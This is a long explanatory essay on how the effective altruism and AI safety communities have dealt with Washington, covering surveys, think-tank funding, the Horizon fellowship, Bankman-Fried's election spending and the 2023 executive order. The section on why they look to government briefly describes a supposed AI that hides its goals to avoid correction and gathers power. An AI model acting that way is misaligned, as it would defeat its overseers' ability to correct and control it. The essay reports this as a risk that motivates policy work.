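# How the effective altruism and AI safety communities have dealt with the US federal government

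## Who the communities are and how they can influence Washington

Effective altruism (EA) is a loosely organised movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for how they can do the most good with their time and money. It took shape in the late 2000s and early 2010s. An AFP explainer in The Standard traces its ideas to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that someone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also make sacrifices for strangers abroad. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance to found GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate at least a tenth of their income. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Singer (2026) puts the movement at tens of thousands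 of people worldwide. Their main causes are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and catastrophes that threaten all of humanity, including one caused by advanced AI.

People who worry about that last danger have long disagreed about how to deal with the US federal government. Some advise officials quietly, some campaign in public, some work through elections, and some prefer to stay away. The disagreement mattered more as AI grew more powerful, and by September 2026 Trump administration officials were attacking EA by name.

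### Three overlapping communities

The rationalist community formed online around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who was already arguing in the 2000s that an AI far smarter than people might kill everyone. Its members meet on the forum LessWrong and on blogs such as Astral Codex Ten, and they care about reasoning well, especially with probabilities. Many of them are also effective altruists, and *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist leader carried by the Hindustan Times, describes the two groups as having blended. But rationalists aren't expected to give money away, and the community's wider readership is less alarmed about AI than its reputation suggests. In a 2025 survey of Astral Codex Ten readers, 43% were somewhat or extremely worried about existential risk from AI and 35% were not very worried or not worried at all, according to *The General Social Survey and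 the ACX Survey*.

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, advocates, funders and writers who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Many of its technical researchers study alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Many members came through EA or rationalism, others came through university computer science or national security, and some want nothing to do with EA or rationalism. Many effective altruists work on other causes, such as malaria or chicken welfare. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that about 70% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about as many rated global health and poverty that highly. The respondents most involved in EA leaned further towards AI.

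None of these groups has a leader who can speak for it. EA "has no leader or spokesperson", according to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). MacAskill explained in his 2023 essay *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* that nobody owns the name, anyone can join, and no chief executive is responsible for the whole movement. Money is more concentrated. At the time of the essay, Open Philanthropy, backed by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supplied around 70% of the funding for building the movement. It has been called Coefficient Giving since late 2025.

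The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups, is the closest thing EA has to a headquarters. In 2025 it set out to build a network of public spokespeople, but it cut the effort back because its small communications team could not handle the coordination, according to its *Building sustainable momentum* (2026). An official who wants to make a deal with EA therefore has nobody to negotiate with. MacAskill also noted that onlookers tend to treat any one person's actions as representative of everyone, so a single member's remark can affect how officials see hundreds of people who never agreed to it.

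### Members' politics and backgrounds

Nolan and Forlini (2026), in Fortune's *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, call the movement a textbook political target for Trump, partly because 70% of its members lean left. That figure comes from the 2024 EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities ran and published on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. It describes only the 2,078 people who chose to answer, and only about a third of them live in the United States. It also combines people who call themselves "left" with those who call themselves "centre left". The "left" share fell between 2022 and 2024, while the "centre left" share rose.

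The same survey found that 68.8% of respondents were men, 75% were white, and the median age was 31. Almost 30% of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the world's top 25. Only 3.8% of respondents lived in Washington, though that share has risen since the early surveys. About half of the Washington respondents put themselves in the highest category of involvement.

Other surveys show where the communities differ politically. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) compares technical alignment researchers with people active in other EA causes. *2022 Survey Results*, an older and very small LessWrong poll, offers limited data on the rationalists.

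| Sample | Approximate size | Political leaning |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 EA Survey | 2,078 | 70% left or centre left; 11.9% centre; 7.3% libertarian; 4.5% right or centre right |
| Active EAs, 2024 | 250 | about 80% progressive; 2 conservatives |
| Alignment researchers, 2024 | 125 | about 55% progressive; 4 conservatives |
| LessWrong users, 2022 | under 200 | 33.9% libertarian; 27.3% liberal; 16.4% social democratic |

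Rationalists and alignment researchers look less uniformly progressive than effective altruists, but conservatives are scarce in all three groups. In one breakdown, 77% of American effective altruists were on the left and 2.1% on the right, a steeper tilt than the headline figure. This is a disadvantage for anyone seeking a hearing from a Republican White House, and the 2024 comparison warned that the lack of conservatives could cause problems as both communities took up policy advocacy.

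### Why they look to government

In the most common account of how AI could cause a catastrophe, companies build systems that can pursue goals over long periods with little supervision, and nobody has a reliable way to make those goals match what people want. A capable enough system with the wrong goals would have reason to hide them to avoid being corrected, and to gather power, which helps with almost any goal. Of the 17 specialists interviewed in 2023 and early 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), seven accepted some version of this account and two rejected it. Others pointed to misuse, extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human influence. One of the 17, the researcher David Krueger, thought the underlying issue was that "we're really bad at solving global coordination problems". Government can help with coordination because a company that slows down to be careful may lose ground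 to its rivals, whereas a law can bind all of them, and states can negotiate with other states.

Members' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe vary widely. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a private summit on existential risk answered the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, but individual answers ran from 5% to 95%. They put advocacy first among the fields that most needed significantly more resources, followed by policy and governance. Only 15% picked technical safety research. People who doubt the danger seldom attend such a summit, so these results are weak evidence of what AI experts in general believe.

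### How federal policy gets made

A president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies without waiting for Congress, sometimes within hours of a crisis. But an order cannot override a law, and the next president can cancel it. The White House has only about 2,000 staff, according to *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Most of the people and money are in the agencies, which turn broad instructions into rules, contracts and tests. The Commerce Department, for example, controls exports of advanced chips. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

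Only Congress can pass a statute, which lasts until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. A bill normally has to clear a committee and then both chambers, and in the Senate most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, more seats than either party usually holds. The president can then veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Stand-alone bills rarely pass, so legislators attach their proposals to bills that Congress feels it must pass, such as the annual defence authorisation. Congress can also override state laws, a power known as preemption. This matters for AI because states such as California and New York have passed safety laws while Congress has moved slowly.

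One week in June 2026 showed the difference in speed. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary testing of the most advanced models. That same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of an AI bill. The order needed only Trump's signature to take effect, while the bill still faced all of those hurdles.

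Members of Congress cannot master every subject they vote on, so they rely heavily on their staff. Staffers draft bills, prepare hearings and decide which outside experts get a meeting, and a strong one can rise from intern to an influential policy job in two or three years. Fellowships temporarily place people with outside expertise in congressional offices and agencies, often paid for by a charity or foundation, and can let them avoid the government's slow hiring process. New administrations also recruit from think tanks whose views they like.

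Much of the appeal of these jobs is being in place before a crisis, since someone who starts building relationships only after it begins may be too late. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the September 11 attacks, and long-time biosecurity specialists quickly became sought-after advisers when COVID-19 arrived.

### Insiders and outsiders

People in the AI safety community who want to influence Washington tend to work either as insiders or as outsiders. Insiders rely on private advice, trusted relationships and government jobs, and usually use cautious language. Outsiders rely on public statements, the press, protest and open campaigning, and are usually blunter. Many people do some of each, or switch as their jobs change.

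Both approaches could plausibly work. Insiders give busy officials a workable proposal when they need one, which works only if the officials already trust them. Outsiders try to change which proposals are politically safe for officials to support. Elected politicians who hear about AI from voters and reporters have a reason to act that a private briefing can't give them. Public campaigning may matter most for policies whose benefits are spread thinly across the public, since no industry will lobby for them.

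People who give blunt warnings can lose access to officials. An official who thinks extinction talk is absurd, or who reads it as an attack on the president's policy, may stop returning calls. People who have access may also soften their warnings to keep it. The 80,000 Hours guide points out that White House staff must advance the administration's policies whatever they personally believe. Someone outside government who hopes to be invited back faces a weaker version of the same pressure, and may not notice giving in to it.

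The specialists interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* disagreed about where the balance lay. Some said the community had made a mistake by neglecting policy in the past, and some said its mistake was putting people off with weird or extreme views. A few thought calling for a pause in AI development had been unhelpful. Two or three years later, one respondent to the summit survey wanted "much more" effort on a slowdown or pause. The respondent conceded that this would be very difficult, but considered every plan that kept development at full speed fragile.

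MacAskill describes a culture in EA in which people ask around before starting a major project and hold back if most others think it harmful. This probably favours caution in dealings with Washington, because insiders worried about their relationships there can object to a planned open letter, while campaigners can hardly object to a quiet meeting that nobody mentioned.

### What the evidence can and cannot show

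The evidence on the communities' attitudes towards Washington is patchy and comes mostly from forum posts, surveys, interviews, grant announcements and news reports. Forum posts are the richest source, because people explain their reasoning and others reply, but they do not show what the average member thinks. Far more people read the EA Forum than write on it. In the year to August 2023, about 13,700 people logged in and about 4,400 of them commented. One poll on the site about slowing AI, *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, drew only 39 votes. Of these, 26% were for a pause now, 31% for other regulation and 5% for speeding up, and the poll's author warned against relying on the result.

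Even members of these communities misjudge what their peers think on average. In the 2024 survey of effective altruists and alignment researchers, most alignment researchers did not expect human-level AI within five years, but they predicted that their colleagues did. The effective altruists overestimated how promising their peers found work on AI risk. A few prolific and worried writers could cause such misjudgments, though the survey did not test for this.

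Surveys reach more people but cannot prove that their respondents are representative. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, on the methods behind the EA Survey, says that nobody has a full list of effective altruists to check a sample against, and that less involved people probably answer less often. The results of surveys of "leaders" depend on who chose the people to invite. One critic of the February 2026 survey guessed that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI risk, and another named groups with different outlooks, including Pause AI activists and the circle around Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* approached several people at MIRI but did not manage to interview any of them.

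Grants show what a funder paid for, but seldom the advice or worries that came with the money. Reporters can sometimes get officials to describe what happened in a meeting, but usually from only one side. The insider approach leaves the least evidence, because a private warning that changed an official's mind may never be reported, and neither may a decision to withhold one.

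## From avoiding government to training people for it, up to 2021

For most of the 2000s and 2010s, the people who worried most about advanced AI put little effort into government. Much of their thinking came from two small research groups: the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky founded in 2000 and which later became MIRI, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford University. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe both groups as focused on alignment as a technical problem. Both groups also thought AI would probably improve very suddenly at some point, which explains much of their lack of interest in politics.

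### The case for technical research over politics

Yudkowsky (2008) set out the reasoning in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter that sorts strategies by how many people must cooperate. A "local" strategy needs one group with enough talent and money. A "majoritarian" strategy needs most members of a large body to cooperate, as when a movement wins over a legislature. A "unanimous" strategy fails if anyone defects. Yudkowsky classed slowing a dangerous technology as majoritarian and halting it as unanimous, and he considered unanimous strategies impossible.

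He thought political change was possible but slow and costly. Movements could take decades to win and needed luck, and history books tend to leave out the many that failed. He expected raising a hundred million dollars for research to be hard too, but far easier than changing global politics.

The deeper argument was that a law might not prevent catastrophe even if it passed. Legislation might require researchers to publish their safety plans, or penalise those whose systems did damage. Yudkowsky granted that this could be enough if no single AI could cause a global catastrophe, but he doubted this was so. An AI that became able to improve itself might overtake everyone else in weeks, and its goals would then determine what happened to humanity. If ninety-nine laboratories obeyed a safety law and the hundredth built that system, the law would have failed. Someone therefore had to work out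 how to build a safe AI before anyone built an unsafe one.

Yudkowsky did write that if no sudden jump came, it should be possible to switch to a strategy for making most AIs safe. But by his own account such strategies take decades, so anyone who waited for clear signs of gradual progress would start late.

Two years later, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) responded to Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun, who had suggested restricting such technologies worldwide. They argued that a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce because AI would give its owners a competitive edge and, if well designed, could help to eradicate diseases and avert nuclear war. They also recommended starting work on ways for countries to cooperate on AI and avoid an arms race, which the competitor most willing to trade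 safety for speed might win. But the institute was small, and its main approach was research on "Friendly AI", meaning AI with benevolent motives that stay stable as it rewrites itself. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, an early series of posts on strategy, discussed options that included raising awareness of the danger, forming a Friendly AI team and finding ways to confine an AI.

This outlook drew people towards technology companies, because anyone who expected a single project to decide the outcome had good reason to care more about who ran it than about who chaired a Senate committee. Yudkowsky, for example, introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to MIRI's lead donor, Peter Thiel, who became the company's first investor.

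Researchers at FHI were writing about governance by 2016, but in general terms rather than about specific bills. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, asked how the prospect of AI far beyond human ability should change people's views on policy, whatever their politics. People who care a lot about economic equality and people who care little start from different positions, but the new circumstances might give both a reason to move in the same direction. They called this a "vector field" approach. The paper called for more effort on safety and global coordination, and left concrete policies to later work.

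Both communities worried that developers racing to be first would spend less on safety research, and would resist delays for testing or any safeguard that made a system perform worse. Warning officials could encourage such a race, because the claim that superintelligent AI could transform the world also gives a government a reason to want it first. A promise not to race would be of little use unless the other side believed it. Careless talk of a race could also do harm. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, warned in the 2023 revision of its *Working in US AI policy* (2019) that even a mistaken belief in a race could intensify rivalry, as it said had happened with nuclear weapons.

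### First contacts with federal officials

In 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for information about AI and published a report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Bill Hibbard, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin, sent a reply about transparency in AI. Anyone could answer the request, and Hibbard was respondent 96, so replying involved little access to the White House. Hibbard also posted a response to the finished report on the web page *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, complaining that the report underestimated AI's impact.

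Some contacts with government were closer by 2019. In *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, an 80,000 Hours interview from that year, OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, said he spent perhaps half his time explaining AI to policymakers and others. Political staffers everywhere told him they needed more to read on the subject. Clark also thought AI researchers talked too little to armed forces, and noticed a growing stigma around the topic. He accepted that sensitive information could leak in such conversations, but argued that if researchers treated militaries as adversaries, nobody would listen to their safety ideas once the United States and China had autonomous drone swarms in the South China Sea.

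In the same interview, Miles Brundage, who had moved from FHI to OpenAI, challenged the older case against politics. He thought people had exaggerated the difference between short-term and long-term AI problems, partly because they were too confident that AI would have little effect until it suddenly had an enormous one. He saw growing evidence that the change would be more gradual. If he was right, officials would have time to learn, and the habits and contacts they formed while dealing with weak systems might still be useful with much stronger ones.

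### The Georgetown think tank

The largest grant for teaching officials about AI came from Open Philanthropy, which in January 2019 recommended $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The think tank would advise government on security and new technologies, starting with AI. Georgetown titled its announcement *Largest US center on artificial intelligence and policy comes to Georgetown*.

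Open Philanthropy explained its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected demands for government action to become more frequent as AI advanced. It thought that whether such action helped or hurt would depend on details nobody could foresee, so it wanted officials to have good advice when those demands came.

Open Philanthropy also disagreed with many national security officials about the pursuit of technological superiority. It thought that a single-minded pursuit could make the worst risks from AI much greater, and hoped well-advised officials would take accidents and arms races seriously. It had paid for outreach about *Technology Roulette*, a report in which Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, argued that these officials were too focused on superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents.

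The case rested largely on CSET's first director, Jason Matheny. He had run IARPA, the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies, and sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. He was also known to people worried about extinction, and Yudkowsky and colleagues had cited his 2007 paper on reducing that risk. Open Philanthropy checked his reputation with leaders in defence and intelligence, and believed he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. His founding team included veterans of the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy.

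Open Philanthropy also listed its doubts about funding CSET. Advice might come too early to be useful, since the risks were speculative and poorly understood. If Matheny left, Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support. Although it was alarmed about AI, it also worried that regulation "could be premature and might be harmful at this time", and that the Washington think tank might prompt such regulation by drawing attention to the subject. It trusted CSET to communicate carefully, but gave no criteria for deciding when regulation would no longer be premature.

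Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, bringing its three grants to almost $102 million. CSET grew to more than 50 full-time staff and published over 120 reports, but these figures don't measure whether its work changed any official's decisions.

### Advice to take government jobs

Career advisers were moving in the same direction. While at FHI, Brundage wrote *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* for 80,000 Hours. Soon afterward, 80,000 Hours published an interview with him, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (2017). It still treated the subject mostly as open questions, such as who would decide when a smarter-than-human AI was safe to deploy and whether the world needed a treaty to prevent an arms race.

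By 2019, 80,000 Hours was advising people to take jobs in American policy. It wrote on the EA Forum that there was room for "hundreds of people" to build expertise that might eventually let them work on the most relevant parts of AI policy. It told thoughtful Americans, especially those who could get into a top graduate school, that this might be one of their highest-impact options, and it hired a specialist, Niel Bowerman, to help them. The advice drew on conversations with three senior officials, three other federal employees and three congressional staffers, among others.

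The 2023 revision gives a rough calculation behind such numbers. At least 20 senior offices would probably influence policy on advanced AI. If a newcomer has about a 10% chance of reaching a senior role, then perhaps 200 people should pursue one. The revision also reports that federal employees seldom felt responsible for remarkably good outcomes, and more often thought they had stopped a policy that would have done unintended harm. 80,000 Hours could not vet their success stories, but expected AI policy to follow the same pattern.

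That pattern fit the theory behind both the think tank and the career advice. Under that theory, government would sooner or later act on AI, possibly in a hurry, and early choices can be hard to reverse. Once a law puts one agency in charge of a subject, for example, that agency has a reason to defend the arrangement even if it works badly. Well-informed people should therefore be in place beforehand to spot such problems. In the meantime they should ask for little, because a bad early rule could be worse than none. *The US AI policy landscape* reflects the same idea, and the Horizon fellowship later applied it.

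Supporters of the theory raised many of the objections themselves. 80,000 Hours thought the typical person on this path would have little impact. To have much, they would need to be in the right office at the right time, know what to do there, and face a problem that needed their help but could still be solved. Even in 2023 it generally recommended a policy job at a leading AI company over a similarly senior one in Washington, partly because the companies were closer to the technology. It also warned that some kinds of government involvement could worsen a race, and shared MacAskill's worry that people can hold one member's conduct against the whole movement.

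The funder and the advisers were not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest funder. The people 80,000 Hours thanked for conversations and comments included Luke Muehlhauser, who had investigated the CSET grant for Open Philanthropy, and two of CSET's founding staff.

### The charge that bans were "gauche"

In *Our current big stupid* (2024), a LessWrong user called robo judged that the community had made a stupid mistake between 2013 and 2023. Robo wrote that people who wanted to stop others from building dangerous AI had responded by researching how to build AI, and had considered the obvious alternative, asking governments to outlaw it, "gauche". In robo's account, they were unprepared when the public turned out to be somewhat open to regulation.

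Writing from the time only partly supports this. Yudkowsky and his co-authors considered laws and treaties but preferred research, citing speed and enforcement. By 2019 Open Philanthropy was spending tens of millions of dollars on policy advice. One reader objected that, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, nobody could reasonably have expected politicians to care about the subject. That is plausible, but it does not explain why so few people had prepared for when politicians did care.

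Papers and grant pages are poor evidence of a social mood, though, which is what "gauche" describes. People's recollections support robo's claim more. A commenter on *AI regulation is unsafe*, another LessWrong post, described strong "cultural pressures against policy advocacy" and said they had often seen people use appeals to unity to discourage others from communicating with policymakers. One of robo's readers recalled that, as late as early 2023, Yudkowsky considered anyone attempting AI policy hopelessly naive and thought they should first try to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, just to learn how hard policy is. Another reader mentioned a perception that LessWrong leaned libertarian and preferred plans in which clever technical friends save the world. These accounts rely on memory, and some come from people who wanted more advocacy, so they may be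 exaggerated.

The complaint about preparation is harder to answer. Bostrom and colleagues had left concrete policies for later, and Open Philanthropy had worried that regulation would come too soon. Someone working on how governments could respond to AI emergencies told robo that much of the AI governance community kept to ideas officials were already willing to consider. The same person added that there were few serious conversations about what governments should do if concern became much greater. Advocates of open lobbying would later try to fill that gap.

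## Access and backlash under the Biden administration, 2022 to 2024

### Bankman-Fried's election spending

Effective altruists' first large venture into federal politics was about pandemics rather than AI. Its main backer was Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of the movement's richest donors. In 2020 his brother Gabe, a former trader and congressional aide, started Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group that Sam funded. The group hoped to get $30 billion for preventing outbreaks into a $3.5 trillion spending bill.

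Some specialists told The American Prospect that an item as small as the $30 billion for pandemic prevention might pass if nobody turned it into a political fight. But no group of voters would miss it, and negotiators short of money cut items like that first. Congress approved nothing close to $30 billion. *EA Shouldn't Try to Exercise Direct Political Power* (2022), an EA Forum post, quotes a supporter of a bolder plan who thought pandemic prevention lacked a member of Congress who treated it as a core issue.

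Protect Our Future, a political action committee (PAC) that opened in January 2022, could raise and spend unlimited sums to elect such people. By the end of June it had raised $28 million, including $23 million from Bankman-Fried, according to FactCheck.org's *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022). By late July it had spent $21.3 million, all of it on Democratic House primaries.

More than half of that went to one House primary in Oregon, where Carrick Flynn was running on pandemic prevention. Flynn had written the 2018 paper on superintelligence policy with Bostrom and Dafoe. The PAC spent $10.5 million supporting him and almost $940,000 attacking his main rival, the state legislator Andrea Salinas. Willamette Week reported in 2022 that this was a record for a single PAC backing a candidate in a House primary.

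Two other PACs helped Flynn, and Bankman-Fried's money had reached both. One, whose stated purpose was to support Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in politics, spent $846,000 on Flynn, who is white. Its only donor was Protect Our Future, but because it started spending late, it did not have to disclose that donor until after the vote. The other, House Majority PAC, had ties to Speaker Nancy Pelosi and usually opposed Republicans. It started backing Flynn only after Bankman-Fried gave it $6 million, the same newspaper reported in May 2022.

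Flynn came second of nine, with about half as many votes as Salinas. Daniel Eth (2022) found this encouraging in *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*. Flynn had only recently moved back to Oregon, had voted in 2 of the previous 30 elections and had few local allies, all problems that Eth thought a future candidate could avoid. Eth guessed that more than 30% of American effective altruists would have at least a one-in-five chance of reaching Congress if they committed to a local community and learned to talk to voters. He also noticed that opponents attacked the cryptocurrency money and mostly ignored EA.

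Carol Greenough, a local Democratic organiser, replied that the discussion lacked basic awareness of the local campaign. Despite constant advertising, voters could not work out what Flynn had done. Fewer than ten Oregonians outside his family had given to his campaign, while Salinas had received more than 750 contributions from Oregonians. Greenough thought the attack advertisements had made government look corrupt, which does not help people who want government to prevent pandemics. She also thought donors would have achieved more by taking their ideas to Salinas. Other candidates backed by Protect Our Future won, but one of them, Lucy McBath, was already in Congress, so those wins don't show that the money decided the races.

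FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. According to *Washington Post Investigation*, ChainCatcher's summary of the newspaper's reporting, Gabe resigned from the lobbying group and its interim director conceded that its future was uncertain. Days before the collapse, Elmore (2022) had warned in *Should we be doing politics at all?* that campaigns give people incentives to lie or misrepresent. After the collapse, one EA Forum user blamed the movement's lack of political diversity, saying it had left too few people to question a donor who gave mostly to Democrats. Jeff Kaufman (2026) wrote in *Coming Around to Political Donations* that his donation to Flynn had taught him to look for early signs that a candidate appeals to voters, such as having already won a local election.

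### The Horizon fellowship

Open Philanthropy was also developing a less conspicuous means of access to Washington. In 2021 it advertised a fellowship to train people who knew about AI or biotechnology and help them find work in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022), a grant page from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, lists $2,869,940 for the first group. Remco Zwetsloot, who ran the programme, had seen technically skilled people lose out when he was hiring for CSET because they had never worked in policy. In 2022 the programme became a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

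Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews and short paid work tests, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. Zwetsloot described the rest of the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training, then talk to possible hosts, and each side decides whether it wants the other. Horizon then pays the fellow for a year or two of full-time work on subjects the fellow and host agree on.

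In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000. By July 2026 pay ranged from $78,000 for junior fellows to more than $190,000 for senior ones, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026). Zwetsloot wanted the pay to stay modest enough that fellows would later accept a government salary. The host office gets an extra expert without paying a salary, which explains much of the appeal to offices with small budgets.

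Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) drew wide attention to the arrangement. According to Politico, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in agencies or on Capitol Hill. Three senators leading Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

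Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder had policy interests. He called the placements a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows.

Zwetsloot replied that the programme pursued no particular policy goals, did not direct fellows to particular offices and did not screen for belief in long-term AI risks. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the organisation had played no active part in screening or placing fellows, and denied that money motivated anyone involved. Both pointed out that other groups, such as TechCongress, also pay for fellows in Congress.

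Early documents complicate the reply about screening. In a 2021 question-and-answer session, *AMA The new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, the organisers said they were "particularly excited" to support people who shared Open Philanthropy's focus on long-term implications. The application form, which *Technology Policy Fellowship* reproduces, included a question about how applicants' plans aligned with the funder's goals. *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy* gave the aim as growing the community around the funder's "longtermism-motivated" work, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. However, a 2022 document that Politico found also said the programme valued ideological diversity. The original fellowship recruited partly for shared concerns, though Horizon may well have dropped that preference once it became independent.

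The conservative Washington Examiner repeated the criticism in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025). It counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, a split that makes it hard to describe Horizon as a Democratic operation. It also reported that Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. That is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent organization, so even if the money covered several years, Horizon depended heavily on the couple behind Good Ventures. Horizon replied that it had many donors, that it took no policy positions, and that hosts decided what fellows worked on.

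The Examiner's best example of influence was a bill from Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow. The bill would give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Banks's office would not say whether the fellow had worked on it, and many Republicans wanted to limit chip sales to China anyway. The placements gave fellows access to people writing laws, but neither outlet found a provision that existed because of a fellow.

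### ChatGPT, the open letters and Congress

OpenAI released ChatGPT the same month FTX collapsed, and within a few months members of Congress needed a view on AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, which also provoked much anger. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the quarrel as an emerging conflict of identity between people most concerned about AI's existing social effects and people most concerned about more powerful future systems.

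In May, the Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, released a shorter statement, a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, so officials who took the risk seriously could now cite the companies themselves.

Open Philanthropy also became considerably less cautious about AI policy. In 2019 it had worried about prompting premature regulation. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its work on AI policy, saw no consensus on how to respond to AI, or even on whether to speed it up or slow it down. In 2023 he wrote that much had changed, and that he now tentatively thought some policies would improve the odds of a good outcome.

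Most of the people who gained access had already been in Washington for some time. Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, had worked in the Biden White House before taking over RAND, a large research organisation that advises government. He recommended AI licensing to the House Science Committee. His colleague Jeff Alstott, who had also worked in the White House, testified to a Senate panel in September 2023 about AI's existential risks, particularly those involving biological weapons. Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed a framework that included licences for developing advanced AI.

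Schumer also held AI Insight Forums, closed to the press, where senators met executives and researchers. At least two Horizon fellows and at least one critic of the EA view attended the September forum. ChatGPT probably did more than either letter to create demand for advice, though the events came too close together to separate their effects. Years of placing people in Washington then affected who was available to give that advice, much as 80,000 Hours and the funders of CSET had expected.

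Much of the advice stayed private. In April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people at the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the email's recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal was unfinished.

Some people in the community were uncomfortable with how insiders talked about AI. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023), a dialogue with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the other participant agreed that "we're systematically misleading people about how worried we are". On this view, the problem was partly tone, because people who feared a catastrophe described AI's risks and benefits so evenly that listeners couldn't tell they were afraid.

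### The executive order and the AI Safety Institute

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to require companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, which was more than any model then on sale had used. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The order directed agencies to write standards for these tests, and had long sections on discrimination, privacy, workers and the government's own use of AI.

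Biden's executive order on AI did not let the government stop a company from releasing a model, even if the company had reported that the model looked dangerous. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress, made this objection in the discussion under his 2025 post *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now (Post 4 of 7 on AI Governance)*. He thought the order would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly without further laws. Another participant valued it more, arguing that it had drawn attention to safety testing and made it politically respectable to regulate training as well as release, and that a firm that must report bad results has a strong reason to avoid them.

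Matheny claimed some of the credit at an internal meeting in October 2023, where he said RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due from the White House the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. The claim is believable, although a think tank's chief executive has reason to overstate its influence when talking to staff. It was a modest claim, and RAND had money from Open Philanthropy, expertise in the subject and a leader who had worked in the White House.

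Mark Beall, formerly head of AI policy at the Pentagon, disputed the idea that officials owed their concern about AI to effective altruists. He told VentureBeat in January 2024 that people responsible for American security had worked on AI long before EAs "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles", and that anyone who thought officials were "somehow being duped" was wrong. The breadth of the executive order partly supports him, since most of what it covered was of no special interest to people worried about extinction.

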